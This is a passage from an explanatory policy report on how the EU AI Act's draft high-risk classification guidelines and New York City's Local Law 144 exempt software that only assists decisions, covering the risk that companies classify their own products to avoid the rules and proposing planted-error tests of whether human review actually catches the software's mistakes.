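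The government has fixed some of the problems its own reviews identified. The 2023 amendments extended the directive to decisions about federal employees and required departments to publish assessments and the findings of expert reviews before launch. A fourth review followed, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to publish the changes in late spring 2025, according to its page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

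The questionnaire has also grown from 51 risk questions to 65, and now covers how well a system works for different groups of clients. The balance between areas has barely changed, with impact falling from 33% to 31% of the available points and data from 35% to 33%.

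## Exemptions for software that only assists a decision

Canada's directive covers software that helps an official decide as well as software that decides alone. Two other laws reduce or remove duties when software only helps someone decide. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, and New York City's law on hiring software applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. In both cases, the company that would bear the duties first judges how much its own software influences the decision. The European exemption doesn't apply yet, but New York has enforced its law since July 2023.

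### The four European conditions

The AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, migration and essential services such as credit. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must manage the risks, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, of which a system has to meet only one. The examples below come from the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

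| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or ranking them |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
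| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. This excludes most software that scores job applicants and can also exclude software that evaluates recruiters. In one of the draft's examples, a system looks for inconsistent hiring decisions but also assesses the interviewers' personal characteristics, so it remains high-risk.

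The conditions concern the software's role, which is close to decision significance. Once a system meets one of them, the European Commission sees no need to assess separately how much harm it could do, and accepts that some risk may remain. The provider also does not have to consider whether anyone would notice an error. Suppose a system for filing visa documents mistakenly marks a new bank statement as a duplicate. The officer may skip the statement and refuse the visa, and the applicant may never learn why. The mistake is serious and hard to detect even though the task is narrow and procedural.

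The draft partly protects against this by requiring providers to interpret the conditions narrowly and to check that the system doesn't materially influence the outcome. But providers would probably assume in this check that the system works as intended. A system that marks duplicates correctly doesn't affect the outcome, but it can determine the outcome if it marks the wrong document.

### Adding a person does not lower the class

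Under the draft, a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't also use that oversight as a reason not to classify a system as high-risk. The international medical forum similarly advises categorising software before taking any risk controls into account.

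If the office firm's agent assessed individual customers' creditworthiness and recommended credit limits, the system would therefore be high-risk even if the owner set every limit. The agent's change to a ledger rule would not be high-risk, because bookkeeping isn't on the list. The list can therefore leave out an agent's most expensive mistakes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that the Act has no legal category for agents and that an agent's duties depend on the field it works in, what it does and whose rights it affects.

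Splitting an agent into modules doesn't help the provider get an exemption either. One module might extract details from CVs, another summarise them and a third rank the candidates. The European Commission would assess the three together if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, even if the first would be exempt on its own. Under the international medical grid, by contrast, each module keeps its own category.

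Under the third condition, software may compare a completed decision with earlier ones and prompt someone to reconsider it, provided "proper human review" follows. The draft defines this as meaningful and comprehensive review that also considers the evidence behind the original decision. However, the provider must claim the exemption before selling the system, and so before any customer has reviewed anything. The provider can explain what reviewers should do, but the draft doesn't require anyone to test whether they do it or how many errors they catch.

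### Who decides, and what the public can see

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must write down:

- what the system is for
- why it falls under one of the listed uses
- which condition it meets, and why
- why it doesn't profile people

The provider must also register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the written assessment. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, it can impose a penalty.

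The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept registration but removed two items from the form, including a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk. An employer or researcher will still be able to see which condition the provider relied on, but will need an authority's help to find out why. The European Commission encourages customers to check the public database before buying, and the summary would have made that check more useful.

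A provider can leave even less of a trace by deciding that its system isn't on the list. The duties to document and register apply to listed systems for which the provider claims an exemption. A company that describes its product as a general writing assistant, and never mentions job applicants, would claim no exemption, so an authority would have to find the product some other way. The same is true of medical software that its maker has wrongly placed in class I.

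### Narrow disclaimers

The provider's description of the product therefore matters, as it does for medical software. Under the draft, ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. For example, a provider couldn't prohibit hiring decisions in its contract and then demonstrate CV ranking on its website. If a provider presents a product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the product's purpose.

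DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed AI products are high-risk. It notes that many vendors already advertise their general-purpose tools for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. These vendors would have to change their marketing or their compliance plans.

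A vendor whose materials all clearly exclude use in hiring has a much stronger case, even if some customers ignore the exclusion. A customer that then uses the product to screen applicants may take on the provider's duties. Under the July amendments, the vendor doesn't have to help such a customer or hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system. A small employer could therefore end up responsible for a system whose design it can't inspect.

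DLA Piper also reads the draft as focusing on what a hiring tool does in practice rather than on its stated purpose. That goes further than the text, which calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system is on the list. The two readings give the same result when customers use a tool as its vendor markets it, but not when, for example, a vendor sells a tool only for organising CVs and recruiters start treating its summaries as decisions. It would help if the final guidelines clarified which reading applies.

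### Why there is no compliance record yet

The duties for listed systems don't yet apply, so nobody knows how providers will use the exemption or how often they will misuse it. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

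According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, the registration article formally applied from August 2026 because the postponement covers other parts of the same chapter. This probably makes little practical difference, since the rule for classifying systems as high-risk is among the postponed parts.

The guidelines are also unfinished. The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026, published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. The final version won't bind the courts either, and Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of the year.

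The first years may also produce little data. A system on sale before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid major changes. Providers of AI agents may find such changes hard to avoid, because they often replace the underlying model.

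Interviews offer some evidence of what companies intend. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025. They identified themes including "calculated non-compliance", "positioning to minimize regulatory exposure" and the avoidance of high-risk products. Participants also raised the risk of loopholes and misclassification, and the practical difficulty of classifying systems.

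These themes show that participants were thinking about strategic classification, but not how many companies plan it. The researchers chose participants for their range of views and spoke to them before the draft guidelines existed. "Positioning" could also mean lowering the risk, for example by removing automatic ranking from hiring software, or only changing the description, by keeping the ranking and calling it "sorting".

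### New York's test for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation about a candidate for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

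The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The audit doesn't test whether the tool chooses good employees.

The law applies only if the tool's output serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase in 2023. An employer is covered if it does any of the following:

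1. It relies on the tool's output alone.
2. It gives that output more weight than any other single criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

The second test depends on the weights an employer assigns, which can differ greatly from the influence each criterion has. Suppose an employer averages a software score and a recruiter's score, both out of 100. The two have equal weight, so the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply. But if the recruiter's scores all fall between 70 and 75 while the software's range from 20 to 95, the recruiter's score can change a candidate's average by at most 2.5 points, and the software's by up to 37.5. The software then determines nearly all of the ranking despite the equal weights.

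The employer may be acting in good faith. A busy recruiter who has little basis for telling the candidates apart may give them all similar scores, and the employer may still believe that a person is making the decision.

### The missing audits

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the documents the law requires from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

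The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not use automated tools for hiring. Others may have concluded that their tools don't substantially assist their decisions, a conclusion the law doesn't require them to publish or explain. Some documents may also exist that the students couldn't find, which would be a different failure. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

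The same discretion makes the published audits less informative. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat groups fairly evenly, but an employer whose audit went badly could also stop using the tool without publishing the result, or give a recruiter more say on paper and decide that the law no longer applied.

The European registration rule would solve part of this problem, because a provider that claims an exemption has to put its name on a list. New York could require employers to declare any scoring tool that they use but consider exempt. A researcher could then at least distinguish employers that claim an exemption from those that have published nothing.

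### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about automated hiring tools. When auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected about three-quarters of them. The department had also found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies it reviewed. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

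The gap between one and 17 is strong evidence that the department's checks were weak, because both reviews covered the same companies. It is weaker evidence about employers' compliance, because the auditors counted potential breaches and some of those companies might have a good argument that they are exempt. The 32 companies are also not a reliable basis for estimating a rate for the whole city.

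Better call handling alone probably wouldn't produce many more complaints, because rejected applicants usually don't know whether software scored their applications or how much weight the score had. An employer that has decided it is exempt doesn't have to tell them. The department therefore needs to choose employers to inspect without waiting for complaints.

### When a human decision lowers risk

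An argument for both laws is that software is often safer when a person makes the decision. A recruiter may know that a gap in someone's career was parental leave, or notice that the software misread a foreign qualification. Fully regulating every tool that sorts files would also cost a lot and prevent little harm. An exemption makes sense if the person deciding has the time, information and authority to disagree with the software, and uses them.

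A company can add a person who has none of these and still claim that the software only assists. New York's definition is more vulnerable to this than the European draft, which does not accept a human-review requirement as enough by itself. But European providers also describe the human's role before anyone has observed it, and they could present a recommendation as background information for an expert.

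Two reviewers can have the same job title, sign the same form and fit the same description in an exemption even if one corrects 5% of the software's mistakes and the other corrects 90%. The catch rate measures this difference. Reviewers in the coding studies often caught few errors, so lawmakers shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch 90%.

A recruiter who accepts nearly every recommendation may still be reviewing them carefully, just as a user who approves nearly every action by a coding agent may be. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove good judgement, because the recruiter may be overruling sound recommendations.

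Planted errors provide better evidence. An employer could take old applications, attach recommendations that the file clearly contradicts, and mix them into a recruiter's normal workload. A small test is enough to show that a review is nominal. If the recruiter corrects none of 20 wrong recommendations, the true catch rate is probably below 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that review works well takes more cases, because ten corrections out of 20 would be consistent with a catch rate from about 27% to 73%. The test should also include correct recommendations, to measure how often the recruiter wrongly rejects them.

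A second test could measure how much the software moves decisions. Two groups of recruiters would assess the same borderline applications, but one group would see favourable recommendations and the other unfavourable ones. If the first group invited 80% of the applicants to interview and the second invited 30%, the recommendation would account for a difference of 50 percentage points. It would then be hard for the employer to claim that the software doesn't materially influence its decisions. This test shows whether the exemption should apply. Because following an accurate tool can be reasonable, planted errors are used to show whether the reviewer makes the system safer.

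Both tests must cover the point where the software has its effect. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications, the software shortlists 100, and a recruiter reads those carefully and makes every hiring decision. If the software wrongly rejected 40 good candidates, the recruiter can't recover any of them because she never sees their applications. Her review protects the company against hiring the wrong person but does nothing for the people the software turned away. Reading a random tenth of the 900 rejected applications would reveal about four of the 40, enough to suggest that something was wrong.
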